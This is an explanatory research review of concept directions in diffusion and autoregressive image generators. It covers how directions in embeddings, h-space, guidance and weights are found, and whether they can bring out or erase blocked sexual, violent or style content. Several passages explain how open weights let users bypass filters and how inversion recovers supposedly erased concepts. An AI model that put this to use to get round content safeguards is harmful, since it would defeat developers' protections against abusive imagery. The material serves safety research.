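# Concept directions in image generators: can they be used to produce blocked content, and can they be removed?

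## How image generators turn noise and text into pictures

An image generator, such as Stable Diffusion, Flux, Z-Image or the one inside ChatGPT, is a program that produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. A trained neural network computes the picture rather than assembling it from stored photographs. The network works on long lists of numbers that represent the prompt and the unfinished picture, and at the end another network turns the numbers into pixels. A *latent space* is any of these internal spaces of numbers. A *concept direction* is a vector in such a space that, when added to the numbers, makes the finished picture show more of one concept, such as a smile, a painter's brushwork or nudity.

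Developers try to stop their generators from producing certain pictures, including sexual and violent images, imitations of artists' styles and portraits of real people. Adding a concept direction might bring out content that a developer has blocked, and subtracting or deleting the direction might remove that content. Both depend largely on where the direction sits in the generator and who can access it, so this section first explains how generators work.

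### From a seed to an image

Many generators are *diffusion models*, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until an image remains. Their training runs the other way. The developer takes an image, mixes noise into it in a known proportion, and adjusts the network until it predicts the noise well from the mixture alone. In the notation of Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024), in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, slightly simplified, the mixture is

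noisy image = √a × clean image + √(1 − a) × noise

where a = 1 gives the clean picture and a = 0 gives nothing but noise. The training error is the squared difference between the predicted noise and the noise that went in. No term in it refers to churches or faces, but a network cannot separate noise from a face without capturing a good deal about how faces look.

Predicting the noise amounts to predicting the clean image, because anyone who knows the mixture, the value of a and either the noise or the clean image can calculate the other. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) treats the two forms as mathematically equivalent for this reason. They can still give different results in practice. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020) reports that predicting the clean image produced worse pictures in early experiments.

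Generation begins with the *seed*, a list of random numbers from a normal distribution. (In software, "seed" often means the integer that starts the random-number generator, but here it means the noise itself.) The network predicts the noise in the seed. The program subtracts part of that prediction, rescales the result and runs the network on it again, repeating this many times. It subtracts only part each time because the first predictions are poor. Almost any picture could lie under that much noise, so the network's best estimate of the picture is a blurred average of the possibilities. As the noise decreases, fewer pictures remain possible and the predictions get sharper. Some versions also add a little fresh noise at every step. Without it, the same seed and prompt always give the same picture, so experimenters can keep the seed fixed, change one thing and see the effect.

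Running this process on pixels takes a lot of computation. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) estimated that generating 50,000 pictures with a pixel-based model takes about five days on one high-end graphics processor. They reduced the computation by first compressing images with an autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together. The encoder shrinks an image to a much smaller grid of numbers, and the decoder restores it. The diffusion model learns and works entirely on the small grid, and the decoder runs once, after the last denoising step. In Stable Diffusion 1.4 the grid measures 4 × 64 × 64, or 16,384 numbers, compared with 786,432 for a 512 × 512 colour image. The seed, the predicted noise and every intermediate state are in this compressed form, so a filter that inspects the finished picture can only run at the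 end.

### How the prompt gets in

A separate network, the text encoder, splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector. These vectors are the text embeddings. The image network has to read them somehow, and Rombach and colleagues used *cross-attention* for the purpose. Each position in the unfinished picture produces a query vector Q. Each token produces a key vector K and a value vector V. The layer compares every query with every key and mixes the values accordingly:

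softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

where d is the length of the vectors and the softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. Suppose a patch of a half-finished picture scores 2 against the token "barn" and 0 against the token "sky", after the division by √d. The weights come out at 0.88 and 0.12, and the patch receives mostly barn. The value of a token is simply its text vector multiplied by a matrix of weights, W. If someone adds a vector v to the text vector for "barn", then 0.88 × Wv arrives at the patch, as long as the attention weights stay as they were. In this way a direction in the text embeddings becomes a direction in the picture.

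Older diffusion models use a *U-Net*, a network that squeezes the image representation down to a narrow middle and then expands it again. The activations (the numbers a network computes on the way from input to output) at its narrowest layer are called h-space. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (Kumar, Joly and colleagues, 2026) explains that in these models the text encoder computes the text vectors once, and every cross-attention layer uses those same vectors at every step.

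### Guidance

A network that merely receives the prompt tends to follow it loosely. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, found a cheap way to strengthen its effect. During training they deleted the image's label at random in a share of the examples, so that one network learned to predict noise both with and without a description. During generation they ran it both ways at each step and exaggerated the difference. With a text prompt in place of the label, the rule is

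e = e(no prompt) + w[e(prompt) − e(no prompt)]

where e is the noise that the program then removes and w is the strength. *A Review on Generative AI For Text-To-Image and Image-To-Image Generation* (2025) has the formula in this form. Ho and Salimans write it as (1 + w)e(prompt) − w e(no prompt), which is the same rule with a w smaller by one, a frequent source of confusion when people compare settings. At w = 0 the prompt has no effect, at w = 1 the network's own prompted prediction stands, and above 1 the program goes further than the network did. The price is variety: strongly guided pictures from different seeds resemble one another more.

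The bracket is a vector that points from "any picture" toward "a picture of this", so it is a kind of concept direction. The network recomputes it at every step rather than storing it, because it depends on the current state of the picture as well as on the prompt. If both predictions were exact, the bracket would be, up to scale and with the sign reversed, the gradient of the log-probability that the noisy picture fits the prompt. Removing more of it would then move the picture toward a better fit. Ho and Salimans warn that real networks do not satisfy this condition, and that their bracket need not be the gradient of any classifier. "Toward the prompt" is therefore a useful description of the bracket, but not a mathematical guarantee.

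Guidance can also push an image away from unwanted content. In negative prompting, the user replaces the empty prompt with a description of that content, so the bracketed term points from the unwanted content toward the wanted content. *Semantic Steering for Controllable Generation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists negative prompting among the common methods of suppression.

One step with small numbers shows the arithmetic. Let the compressed picture consist of just two numbers, (0.5, 0.6), at a noise level of a = 0.36, so that √a = 0.6 and √(1 − a) = 0.8. The next, cleaner level is a = 0.64, where the two roots change places. The network predicts the noise (0.5, 0.2) without the prompt and (0.4, 0.3) with it, which makes the bracket (−0.1, 0.1). At w = 7:

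- The guided noise is (0.5, 0.2) + 7 × (−0.1, 0.1) = (−0.2, 0.9).
- Solving the mixing formula for the clean picture gives [(0.5, 0.6) − 0.8 × (−0.2, 0.9)] / 0.6 = (1.1, −0.2).
- Mixing that estimate with the same noise at the new level gives 0.8 × (1.1, −0.2) + 0.6 × (−0.2, 0.9) = (0.76, 0.38), and the next step starts from there.

| Strength w | Guided noise | Estimate of the clean picture | Start of the next step |
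|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.5, 0.2) | (0.17, 0.73) | (0.43, 0.71) |
| 1 | (0.4, 0.3) | (0.30, 0.60) | (0.48, 0.66) |
| 7 | (−0.2, 0.9) | (1.10, −0.20) | (0.76, 0.38) |

Within one step, the effect is exactly proportional to w, so w = 7 moves the result seven times as far from the unprompted one as w = 1 does, along the same line. Over many steps, the effect is no longer proportional, because the network bases each prediction on the picture produced by the previous steps.

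### Newer generators

*Diffusion transformers* have replaced the U-Net in Flux, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Z-Image. Stable Diffusion 3 introduced the design, described in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024). It cuts the compressed picture into small patches, treats each patch as a token, and puts picture and text tokens into one sequence in which they all attend to one another. For a 1024 × 1024 pixel picture in Stable Diffusion 3.5, Li and colleagues count 4,096 picture tokens and 154 or 333 text tokens, across 24 successive blocks. The model in *Z-Image*, by Alibaba's Z-Image Team (2025), also runs both kinds of token through the same weights.

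The text vectors are no longer fixed. Each block changes them based on the emerging picture, so a concept direction measured at one block may not fit another. Kumar and colleagues had to replace part of an older editing method to test it on the newer models, because the way it finds the layers to edit assumes that the text vectors are fixed.

These models also have a different training target. They learn from a straight-line mixture of noise and image, and they predict the velocity, which is the image minus the noise. Each generation step adds a small multiple of the velocity to the current state. The velocity and the mixture together determine the noise, so the guidance formula still works with velocities in place of noise predictions. Strictly, these are rectified-flow models, but *ConceptAttention* (2025), like much of the literature, calls them "diffusion models" for convenience. Generation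 has also become faster. The standard Z-Image model needs about 100 runs of the network per picture with guidance, while Z-Image-Turbo, a variant that Alibaba trained to imitate it, needs eight. The team found that this second training was driven mainly by the exaggerated difference between prompted and unprompted predictions. Turbo's weights therefore now do some of what guidance used to do at each step.

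*Autoregressive* generators build a picture piece by piece instead of denoising it. They predict each piece from the prompt and the pieces before it, as a language model builds a sentence. *Infinity* (2024), from researchers at ByteDance, represents a picture as layers of bits from coarse to fine and predicts one whole layer at a time. It makes random choices along the way rather than starting from a seed in the sense above. Its text vectors stay fixed and enter by cross-attention, so in that respect it is closer to the old U-Nets than Flux is. Autoregressive generators are commercially important, since OpenAI (2025) moved to them from diffusion when it replaced DALL·E with the generator built into GPT-4o.

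### Where a concept direction can live

The text embeddings are the earliest place to add a concept direction. Someone can encode a set of prompts with a concept and a matching set without it, subtract the second set's average embedding from the first's, and add the difference to the embeddings of a new prompt. The rest of the generator then works from the altered embeddings. This method can only separate concepts that the text encoder represents differently.

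*Steering* means changing the activations inside a model while it runs, without changing its weights. Li and colleagues, for instance, record the activations for an unwanted concept and for a safe counterpart in a middle block of the transformer, and use the difference as their direction. Someone has to choose that pair of concepts. A sparse autoencoder can supply many directions at once. It is a small network that rewrites activations as a few active features, many of which each match one concept.

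Guidance adjusts the predicted noise. A second bracketed term can be added for a second concept, with its own strength and a positive or negative sign.

In a deterministic procedure, the seed and the prompt together determine the whole picture. So although the seed looks like featureless static, it can affect whether a given prompt produces a church. Researchers can also run the procedure approximately backward, from a given picture to a seed that reproduces it, a process called inversion. Rusanovsky and colleagues use inversion to look for concepts that a developer has supposedly removed.

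Finally, the model's weights can be edited. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix and adds a constant vector. Permanently adding a concept direction to that constant has the same effect as steering with the direction on every run. Other edits change the matrix, for example so that it maps an unwanted concept's text vector to the original output for a neutral one. An *adapter* (often a LoRA, for "low-rank adaptation") is a small add-on to the weights that people train on few images and share as a separate file. *Concept erasure* means changing a trained model so that it no longer generates a chosen concept.

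### Who can reach what

Most people can use an image generator only through prompts, and the provider controls everything else in the system. A prompt lets them influence the text embeddings, but they can get the vectors they want only if some wording produces them.

A second level adds uploaded images. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes a generator that can transform uploaded pictures, and lists this among the new capabilities that bring new risks. A picture can specify a particular face or body far more exactly than a sentence can. Editing uploaded pictures is now an ordinary way to use a generator. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) advertises more precise editing, and users of the service make four billion images a week.

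*Open weights* are model parameters that anyone can download, run and change. They give users full access to all the places described above, which researchers call white-box access. Users can pick the seed, read and alter the activations, and train the model further. Hardware still limits what they can do, as do licences if users choose to comply, but these limits vary by model. Z-Image-Turbo fits on a consumer graphics card with less than 16 gigabytes of memory. Nvidia's autoregressive Nemotron-Labs-Image, whose weights came out on 25 November 2026, has a reference setup with four data-centre processors and a licence for non-commercial research and evaluation only, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达开放Nemotron-Labs-Image-30B-A3B权重，完整框架部分评测超GPT Image 2* (2026).

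### Filters and internal changes

For ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI describes classifiers that screen the text of a request, others that screen uploaded pictures, and a check of the finished image before the user sees it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes the same foundations and further safeguards. These filters sit around the model, which may still be able to draw what they block. That ability may not matter much as long as the company runs the model on its own machines, because users can't switch the filters off and can only try to get something past them.

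Once a model's weights are public, whoever runs the model also decides whether the filter runs. Kumar and colleagues therefore sort removal methods by whether they change the model itself. External methods leave the original weights alone, and include methods that alter the guidance during generation or attach a sparse autoencoder to the network. Steering is also external by this test, even though it acts in the middle of the network, because deleting the code that adds the vector restores the original model. Internal methods rewrite the weights or replace a layer, and Kumar and colleagues argue that these changes persist even under white-box access. This is true of the edited file, but it doesn't help if the unedited file is already in circulation, and a user with full access can also keep training the edited one.

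Developers can act even earlier by keeping the material out of the training data. The developers of Stable Diffusion 3 filtered out explicit images before training, and Alibaba's team scored its training images for the same purpose. But retraining a finished model is expensive. Training Z-Image took 314,000 processor-hours, or about $628,000, which is cheap for a model of its quality, so a developer who discovers a problem after release is unlikely to want to start again. Rusanovsky and colleagues add that a model can generate objectionable images that were never in its training set, presumably by combining things that were. These limits make erasure appealing, since it is meant to remove one concept from a finished model and leave the others in place.

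Researchers can test whether a concept direction produces blocked content by adding the vector, keeping the seed fixed, and checking whether the concept appears. It is harder to show that removing the direction prevents the model from producing the concept. A model may stop drawing a concept on request because the link from the words to the concept is gone, even though changing the activations or using an unusual seed can still produce it. Rusanovsky and colleagues therefore consider a concept forgotten only if the model can no longer produce it with reasonable likelihood by any means. The removal must also preserve the model's ability to draw everything else, since a model that produced only grey squares would also have forgotten the concept.

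## Finding concept directions inside a diffusion model

Researchers first found concept directions in generative adversarial networks (GANs), the leading image generators before diffusion models. A GAN turns a list of random numbers, its latent vector, into a picture in a single pass. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues, 2023) describes two early ways of finding directions. Shen and colleagues used a classifier to sort generated faces by attributes such as age or pose, fitted the flat boundary that best separated two groups, and took the perpendicular to that boundary as the direction. Härkönen and colleagues used no labels. They collected many latent vectors and took the axes along which these varied most, many of which matched recognisable changes in the picture. A direction found on one image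 made the same change in others. Editing a real photograph this way requires first finding a latent vector that reproduces it, which is called inversion. This is hard in GANs and, according to *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space* (Kwon, Jeong and Uh, 2022), often produces unexpected changes in appearance. Inversion works almost perfectly in diffusion models, so Kwon and colleagues looked for a similar space there.

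### Adding a vector at the narrowest layer

Kwon and colleagues found concept directions in h-space, the activations at the narrowest layer of the U-Net. In their face generator, this layer is an 8 × 8 grid with 512 numbers at each position, or 32,768 in all, compared with 196,608 in the finished picture. A U-Net also has skip connections, which carry fine detail from the contracting half to the expanding half, but none of them feeds directly into this layer. When the researchers tried the other layers, changes to the first six had hardly any visible effect. Changes to the two layers next to the narrowest one worked but were difficult to tune, and changes to later layers left severe artefacts.

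The edit replaces h with h + Δh. To find the Δh for a smile, Kwon and colleagues trained a small network that calculates it from the current activations and the step number. The training uses CLIP, a model that represents pictures and text in a shared space. The error is small when the change in the picture points the same way in that space as the change from "face" to "smiling face", and a second term penalises any drift from the original picture. Training took about 20 minutes on three consumer graphics cards and left the diffusion model unchanged.

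A complication arises when the shifted activations produce a shifted noise prediction. Each denoising step combines two terms:

next state = √a′ × estimated clean picture + √(1 − a′) × predicted noise

where a′ is the value of a at the next level. The predicted noise affects both terms, because it also determines the estimate. Suppose an edit changes the predicted noise by d at a level of a = 0.36, and the next level is a′ = 0.361. The first term then changes by −0.801d and the second by +0.799d, which leaves only about −0.002d. Kwon and colleagues concluded that an edit to both terms is negligible, and when they added random noise to both, the picture looked almost the same as before. Their solution is to use h + Δh for the estimated clean picture and the original h for the noise term, so that the whole −0.801d survives. They call this the asymmetric reverse process, or Asyrp. It needs two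 runs of the network at every edited step.

But the cancellation argument covers only a single step. Small remainders that all point the same way can add up over a thousand steps. Guidance depends on this accumulation, since it changes the predicted noise in both terms and has a large effect on the picture. Haas and colleagues found that they could edit faces using the shifted activations in both terms, with one network run per step. In their comparison, the asymmetric version amplified edits but wasn't necessary for them.

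Kwon and colleagues apply the shift only in the early part of generation, because early steps determine what the picture contains and later ones fill in details. On a scale that runs from 1,000 (pure noise) down to 0, they apply the shift from 1,000 to 513 to add a smile. To turn a portrait photo into a self-portrait by Frida Kahlo, they continue it to 321, because the picture has to change more. The model then continues as usual, except that they add a little fresh noise near the end to improve quality.

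### How regular the directions are

Kwon and colleagues claim that h-space has several properties that would make its directions easy to reuse. The effect is linear, so a larger multiple of the smile vector gives a broader smile. A negative multiple removes the smile, although they trained only for adding one. Vectors for different attributes can also be added together, for example to make a face both younger and sadder.

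The same vector also has the same effect on different images. When Kwon and colleagues averaged the shifts from 20 faces and applied the average to other faces, the results were almost identical to those from individually calculated shifts. They then averaged over the steps as well, and the resulting single vector still worked for the whole editing period, with slight differences in details such as hair. The agreement between steps gets weaker towards the end of generation and for concepts far from the training data. But for common attributes, a concept direction is a list of 32,768 numbers that anyone with the weights can store and apply to a new picture.

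The evidence for these properties is mostly sample pictures. In the larger test, 80 participants compared the h-space edits with those of DiffusionCLIP, a method that retrains the whole model for each attribute. This measured which edits people preferred, not whether the properties hold. Overall, participants chose the h-space version in 95% of comparisons for smiling and sad faces, but in only 63% for Pixar characters and Neanderthals.

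Some of these edits produced images of things outside the training data. A model trained only on churches generated factories and department stores, and a model trained on faces generated Neanderthals. CLIP supplied the concept of a factory, and the church model generated the image with its weights unchanged.

Most of the test models each drew one kind of thing, such as faces or dogs, and took no text prompt. When Kwon and colleagues tried a model trained on ImageNet, which covers a thousand kinds of object, the directions were more specific. One orange, many oranges and a cut orange each had different representations, so they had to collect similar images to find a direction. Edits also rarely changed the overall style or the objects around the main subject. An experiment by Haas and colleagues suggests why. When they swapped the h-space activations of two faces but kept each seed, high-level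 features such as gender were swapped and the backgrounds stayed. Much of the picture reaches the output through the skip connections, which a vector in h-space does not change.

### Finding directions with and without labels

Training a network against CLIP for every attribute is slow and finds only attributes that someone has thought to describe. Haas and colleagues tried three simpler methods on a face generator.

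*Principal components* can be found without labels. Haas and colleagues generated many random faces, saved the h-space activations at every step, and calculated the axes along which the activations varied most. Several of these axes controlled pose, gender, age and smiling. Random vectors of the same length changed the picture only slightly, and longer ones ruined it, so the axes reflect something the model has learned. Someone still has to look at the pictures to find out what each axis does. The method also mostly finds changes that affect the whole face. Smiling was the only local change that Haas and colleagues saw among the components, and closing the eyes did not appear.

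The *Jacobian*, J, gives more local directions. It is the matrix of partial derivatives that shows how much each number in the predicted noise changes when each number in h changes. Its leading right singular vectors are the directions in h that alter the output most. With 32,768 inputs and 196,608 outputs, J would have about 6.4 billion entries at every step, so Haas and colleagues never write it out. They start with a random vector, multiply it by JᵀJ, rescale it and repeat, which turns the vector toward the most sensitive direction. If the output is three times as sensitive to one singular direction as to another, each round stretches the vector nine times as much along the first. If the two components start equal, the first is 6,561 times as large after four rounds. The method starts from a single image and finds changes such as raised eyebrows or an open mouth. The same vectors made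 similar changes in other faces. A mask can limit the search to one region of the picture. In *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023) apply related geometry to the noisy picture and edit that instead of the activations.

*Labelled examples* give a direction whose meaning is known in advance. Haas and colleagues ran an attribute classifier over generated faces and picked those with the highest and lowest scores for an attribute. They took the difference between the two groups' average activations as the vector v, the same calculation as for text embeddings. A few examples were enough for a smile in h-space, while the same calculation on seeds needed more than 200. This method matters most for blocked content, because developers who want to suppress a concept and users who want to bring it out both know which concept they are looking for. They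 need access to the activations and a way to label pictures, and nothing restricts the method to harmless attributes.

### Separating age from glasses

An average difference also picks up whatever tends to accompany the attribute. If older people in the training pictures wear glasses more often, the vector for glasses will contain some age. Haas and colleagues remove the overlap by projection, as others had done for GANs:

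v(glasses without age) = v(glasses) − [v(glasses) · v(age) / |v(age)|²] × v(age)

In a made-up h-space of two numbers, let the glasses vector be (5, 0) and the age vector (3, 4). Their dot product is 15 and the squared length of the age vector is 25, so the fraction is 15/25 = 0.6, which means every step towards glasses includes 0.6 of a step towards old age. Subtracting 0.6 × (3, 4) = (1.8, 2.4) from (5, 0) leaves (3.2, −2.4), which is perpendicular to the age vector because 3.2 × 3 − 2.4 × 4 = 0. The table shows both versions of the glasses vector applied to a face that starts at (1, 2). The last two columns give the face's position along each of the original vectors.

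| Edit | New position | Along glasses | Along age |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 2) | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Add original glasses vector | (6, 2) | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| Add glasses vector without age | (4.2, −0.4) | 4.2 | 2.2 |

The corrected edit leaves age unchanged but has a weaker effect on glasses (3.2 units instead of 5), which a larger multiple can compensate for. Correcting the glasses vector does not correct the age vector (3, 4), which still contains glasses. Projecting glasses out of it gives (0, 4). To protect several attributes at once, Haas and colleagues put their vectors into the columns of a matrix V and calculate [I − V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ]v, where I is the identity matrix. This removes the part of v that is a combination of the protected vectors.

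Haas and colleagues tested the correction on five attributes. They used CLIP to score the changes in 100 random faces, with ten repetitions. The table compares the intended change with the largest unintended one.

| Direction | Intended change, before | Largest side effect, before | Intended change, after | Largest side effect, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 0.26 | gender, 0.31 | 0.24 | glasses, 0.20 |
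| Glasses | 0.32 | age, 0.68 | 0.38 | hat, 0.36 |
| Age | 0.74 | gender, 0.66 | 0.59 | glasses, 0.38 |
| Gender | 0.66 | age, 0.58 | 0.39 | smile, 0.20 |
| Hat | 0.41 | gender, 0.66 | 0.44 | smile, 0.13 |

Before the correction, the glasses vector changed age twice as much as it changed glasses. Afterwards, every vector had its largest effect on its own attribute. But the glasses vector's effect on hats rose from 0.14 to 0.36, almost as large as its effect on glasses. The age vector still added glasses, scoring 0.38 after the correction compared with 0.40 before. Perpendicular vectors in h-space evidently don't guarantee independent changes in the picture, because the rest of the network is not linear. CLIP may also fail to distinguish some of these attributes.

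The same overlap affects suppression, so subtracting the age vector in the made-up example would also remove 0.6 of a step of glasses. Someone who wants to suppress one concept without affecting others can first project the others out of its vector, but must list them and have a usable vector for each. This is easier for faces than for most things. Haas and colleagues found that the principal components were harder to interpret in models trained on churches and bedrooms.

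### Replacing one concept and keeping the rest

The models in these experiments did not take prompts, unlike the generators people use. In *Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2023) worked with Stable Diffusion and looked for concepts in its output instead of its middle layer. They used the *score*, the gradient of the log-probability of a noisy picture given the prompt. It gives the direction in which a small change would make the picture more probable. The score is the predicted noise with its sign reversed, scaled by a factor that depends on the noise level, so the model already calculates it at every step.

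Wang and colleagues treat a prompt as a set of probabilities for concepts. "A portrait of a mathematician" fixes the profession, leaves the style open, and in Stable Diffusion almost always produces a man. They represent a concept as a *subspace*, the set of all vectors that can be made by combining certain directions. A concept with L values needs at most L − 1 directions, so a concept with two values needs at most one. Artistic style has very many values, but if it consists of simpler features such as colour and brushstroke, it needs only as many directions as those features need in total, which is a moderate number.

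To find the subspace, the user writes prompts that differ only in the chosen concept, such as "a man" and "a woman", and subtracts one score from the other. For style, Wang and colleagues used the same mathematician in 28 styles. The edit then replaces the part of the score inside the subspace:

edited score = (I − P) × score(original prompt) + P × score(new prompt)

P is the matrix that projects onto the subspace. If the subspace were the first of two coordinates, and the scores were (1, 2) for the original prompt and (6, 5) for the new one, the edited score would be (6, 2). Plain addition, as in guidance with a second prompt, would also have changed the second coordinate. Unlike a vector in h-space, P depends on the current noisy picture, so the program must recalculate it at every step for every seed.

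Wang and colleagues tested Concept Algebra on 49 unlikely combinations of subject and style, such as a nuclear power plant in a Baroque painting. Ten raters compared the results with those of an ordinary prompt and of a method that adds the style's score without projection. They preferred Concept Algebra in 48% of cases and each of the other two in 16%, and rejected all three in the remaining 20%. So the model could draw many of these pictures better than it did from an ordinary prompt.

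The method can also produce results that may be impossible to get with a prompt. Wang and colleagues averaged the scores for "a male nurse" and "a female nurse", used the average to replace the sex of a nurse in a portrait, and got androgynous figures. A filter that checks only the prompt would detect only the nurse. In another test, a negative prompt of "male" did not make a portrait of a king look less male, but replacing the concept with "female" did. This was a single example with a few seeds, but it shows that subtracting a concept's score and replacing the concept are different operations.

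### When concepts don't separate

The theory behind the formula requires *causal separability*. Two concepts are causally separable if the picture divides into a part that depends only on the first, a part that depends only on the second, and a remainder that depends on neither, and if these parts together determine the whole picture. The probability of the picture is then a product of one factor for each part, along with a factor that neither concept affects. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients:

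score = score from concept 1 + score from concept 2 + the rest

Changing the first concept then changes only the first term. The result also assumes that the model has learned the true distribution of pictures.

Wang and colleagues calculated a sex direction from a buck and a doe and applied it to a portrait of a nurse, but the nurse's gender did not change. Male deer have antlers and men don't, so no part of a picture shows sex independently of species.

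Even separable concepts can interfere. The theorem gives each concept its own subspace, but the subspaces may not be perpendicular. When they aren't, P also captures some of the second concept, much as the glasses vector contained some age.

Food is a harder test than portraits because a plate holds several things and many dishes belong to a region. Zeng, Chen and Wong (2024), in *Understanding the Limitations of Diffusion Concept Algebra Through Food*, treated cuisine as the concept to replace and the ingredient as the content to keep. In principle, the two separate well, since Chinese and Italian cooks both use chicken. To measure the separation inside the model, Zeng and colleagues projected the results of many prompts onto the cuisine subspace and calculated a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when each cuisine forms a tight, separate cluster. They then removed each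 ingredient's average and spread and recalculated the score. A large rise means the ingredients had been shifting the cuisine vectors.

| Test | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts of the form "ingredient in Region cuisine" | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| Prompts of the form "food in region cuisine made with ingredient" | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Regional foods, in the attempt to make bread Japanese | −0.17 | 0.54 |
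| Cooking techniques, applied to raw chicken | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The first two rows differ only in the wording of the prompts, yet the ingredients interfere far less in the second. Separability therefore depends partly on how the prompt is worded, at least in a trained model. The attempt to turn bread into Japanese food produced sushi with a crust-like top. A sandwich became a plate of bread with sushi on it, and chicken in the fast-food style became a burger in the shape of a chicken. The cooking techniques failed for another reason. Their clusters were indistinct even after the correction, and the pictures hardly varied, so that subspace may have contained little to find.

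Often the food stayed the same and its surroundings changed. A request for Asian cuisine, for example, added chopsticks and small bowls of rice. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the odd results may arise because the U-Net's output represents texture more than meaning, and because one prompt per region represents the whole cuisine too narrowly, so that "Japanese" comes to mean sushi. This is a serious problem for removal, because subtracting a supposed cuisine direction that mostly contains chopsticks would remove the chopsticks and leave the food. A test that used chopsticks to identify the cuisine would still count this as a success.

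### Naming directions with text

A person has to interpret principal components, labelled directions require a classifier for every attribute, and Concept Algebra's results can't be reused for another seed. In *SCALEX*, Zeng, Chen and Wong (2025) tried to avoid these three drawbacks by giving Stable Diffusion a prompt and recording the resulting h-space activations as a vector. The prompt labels the vector, and subtracting one such vector from another gives a direction.

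Raw activations were too noisy for this and varied from step to step. Zeng and colleagues therefore added an adapter that other researchers had trained to predict the finished picture from any noise level in one run, and they kept only the activations from the first prediction. This takes about one second per prompt in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and six in the larger Stable Diffusion XL, with no further training. Adding the vector for a portrait of a woman and subtracting the one for a man turned a king into a queen. The man-to-woman direction also worked when they removed the adapter, although they show this only with sample pictures. Kwon and colleagues had left open whether h-space has the same kind of meaning in Stable Diffusion, and this result partly answers that question.

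Zeng and colleagues used the vectors mainly to look for bias. They measured how far the activations for a profession were from those for its male and female versions, and compared these distances with the share of women in pictures generated from the neutral prompt. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, "pilot" was closest to its male version, and fewer than 2% of the pictures showed women. "Teacher" was about equally close to both, and 58% showed women. Distance in h-space is a useful but rough guide to what a model will draw, and it matched the pictures less well for professions between these two. By distance, "doctor" leaned slightly more male than "chef", but 45% of the doctors and only 12% of the chefs were women.

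Because these directions are so easy to compute, researchers don't have to decide beforehand which concepts to look for. Zeng and colleagues recorded vectors for 24,700 food captions and sorted them with a clustering program. The program grouped soups and sandwiches, as expected, but it also formed separate groups for foods on square plates and foods on rectangular plates. Few people would have included square plates in a list of concepts to test. Subtracting the average vector of the square-plate group removed the features of square plates from a new picture.

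A similar approach works for artists' styles. *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) reports that h-space activations for different artists' styles stay in well-separated clusters as noise increases. Kwon and colleagues had rarely managed to change a picture's overall style, but the later result suggests that style is present in h-space even though their method seldom found directions for it.

### Curved paths

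Adding a vector to the activations also changes their size. *Training-free Content Injection using h-space in Diffusion Models* (Jeong, Kwon and Uh, 2024) puts the content of one picture into another by combining their h-space features. According to *GeoNaviDiff* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2026), that work showed that the length of the h-space vector normally rises and falls with the size of the signals in the skip connections, and that breaking this relation causes visible artefacts. Simple addition breaks it even when the added vector is perpendicular to h. If h has length 10 and the added vector has length 5, the sum then has length √125, or about 11.2.

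Sun and colleagues rotate h instead. They move it along the surface of a sphere, so that its direction changes and its length doesn't:

new h = |h| × [cos θ × (h / |h|) + sin θ × u]

where u is a vector of length 1 perpendicular to h, and the angle θ sets the strength of the edit. For small angles this is nearly the same as addition, so the straight directions of Kwon and colleagues remain a good approximation for mild edits. Strong edits are where the two differ. Sun and colleagues also return to GANs for the directions themselves. They take controls from StyleGAN, a GAN in which single channels often match single features, and train one network to translate them all into h-space movements that fit the current picture and step.

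They compared the results with Asyrp's on faces, animals and cars. On faces, the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far a set of generated pictures is from real ones, fell from 53.9 to 26.8, and a measure of unwanted changes elsewhere in the picture fell from 0.18 to 0.08. Both also improved for animals and cars. These figures don't show how much of the improvement comes from the curved path, because the new method also finds its directions differently and recalculates each edit from the unedited picture, which stops errors from accumulating.

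All the h-space methods need a U-Net. Diffusion transformers such as Flux have no narrow middle, so there is nowhere in them to put a stored h-space vector. Zeng and colleagues leave the question of whether these generators have an equivalent to future work. Concept Algebra depends less on the network's design, since the newer models also make a prediction for every prompt, but the problem of the bread and the sushi remains.

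## A learned direction for sexual and violent content in Stable Diffusion

Earlier methods for finding directions either needed a classifier or trained network for every concept or left the choice of concepts to chance. In *Self-Discovering Interpretable Diffusion Latent Directions for Responsible Text-to-Image Generation*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2023) avoided both problems by using Stable Diffusion's own pictures as examples. They searched h-space for directions that would keep sexual and violent content out of pictures.

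### Learning the missing word

Their main example is harmless. They generate images from the prompt "a photo of a female face", then shorten the prompt to "a photo of a face". They mix noise into the images and have the model predict that noise from the shortened prompt. The weights stay frozen. Training can change only a vector c, which starts out random and which the program adds to the h-space activations. The best c is the one with the smallest average error:

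c* = argmin over c of the average of |noise − e(noisy image, step, "a photo of a face", c)|²

This is the usual training error of a diffusion model, except that training adjusts c instead of the weights. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, c has 81,920 numbers.

The shortened prompt fits men's faces as well as women's, so the model's predictions fall somewhere between the two and are wrong in a similar way on every image. A single vector can correct this shared error, but not errors about hair colour or background, which differ from image to image.

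Suppose, for simplicity, that adding c shifts the predicted noise by exactly c. For four images, the predictions miss the correct noise by (3, 1), (2, −1), (2, 1) and (1, −1), where the first number concerns gender and the second hair colour. The c that minimises the mean squared error is the average miss, (2, 0), which reduces the error from 5.5 to 1.5. Its hair-colour component is zero because the hair-colour misses cancel out.

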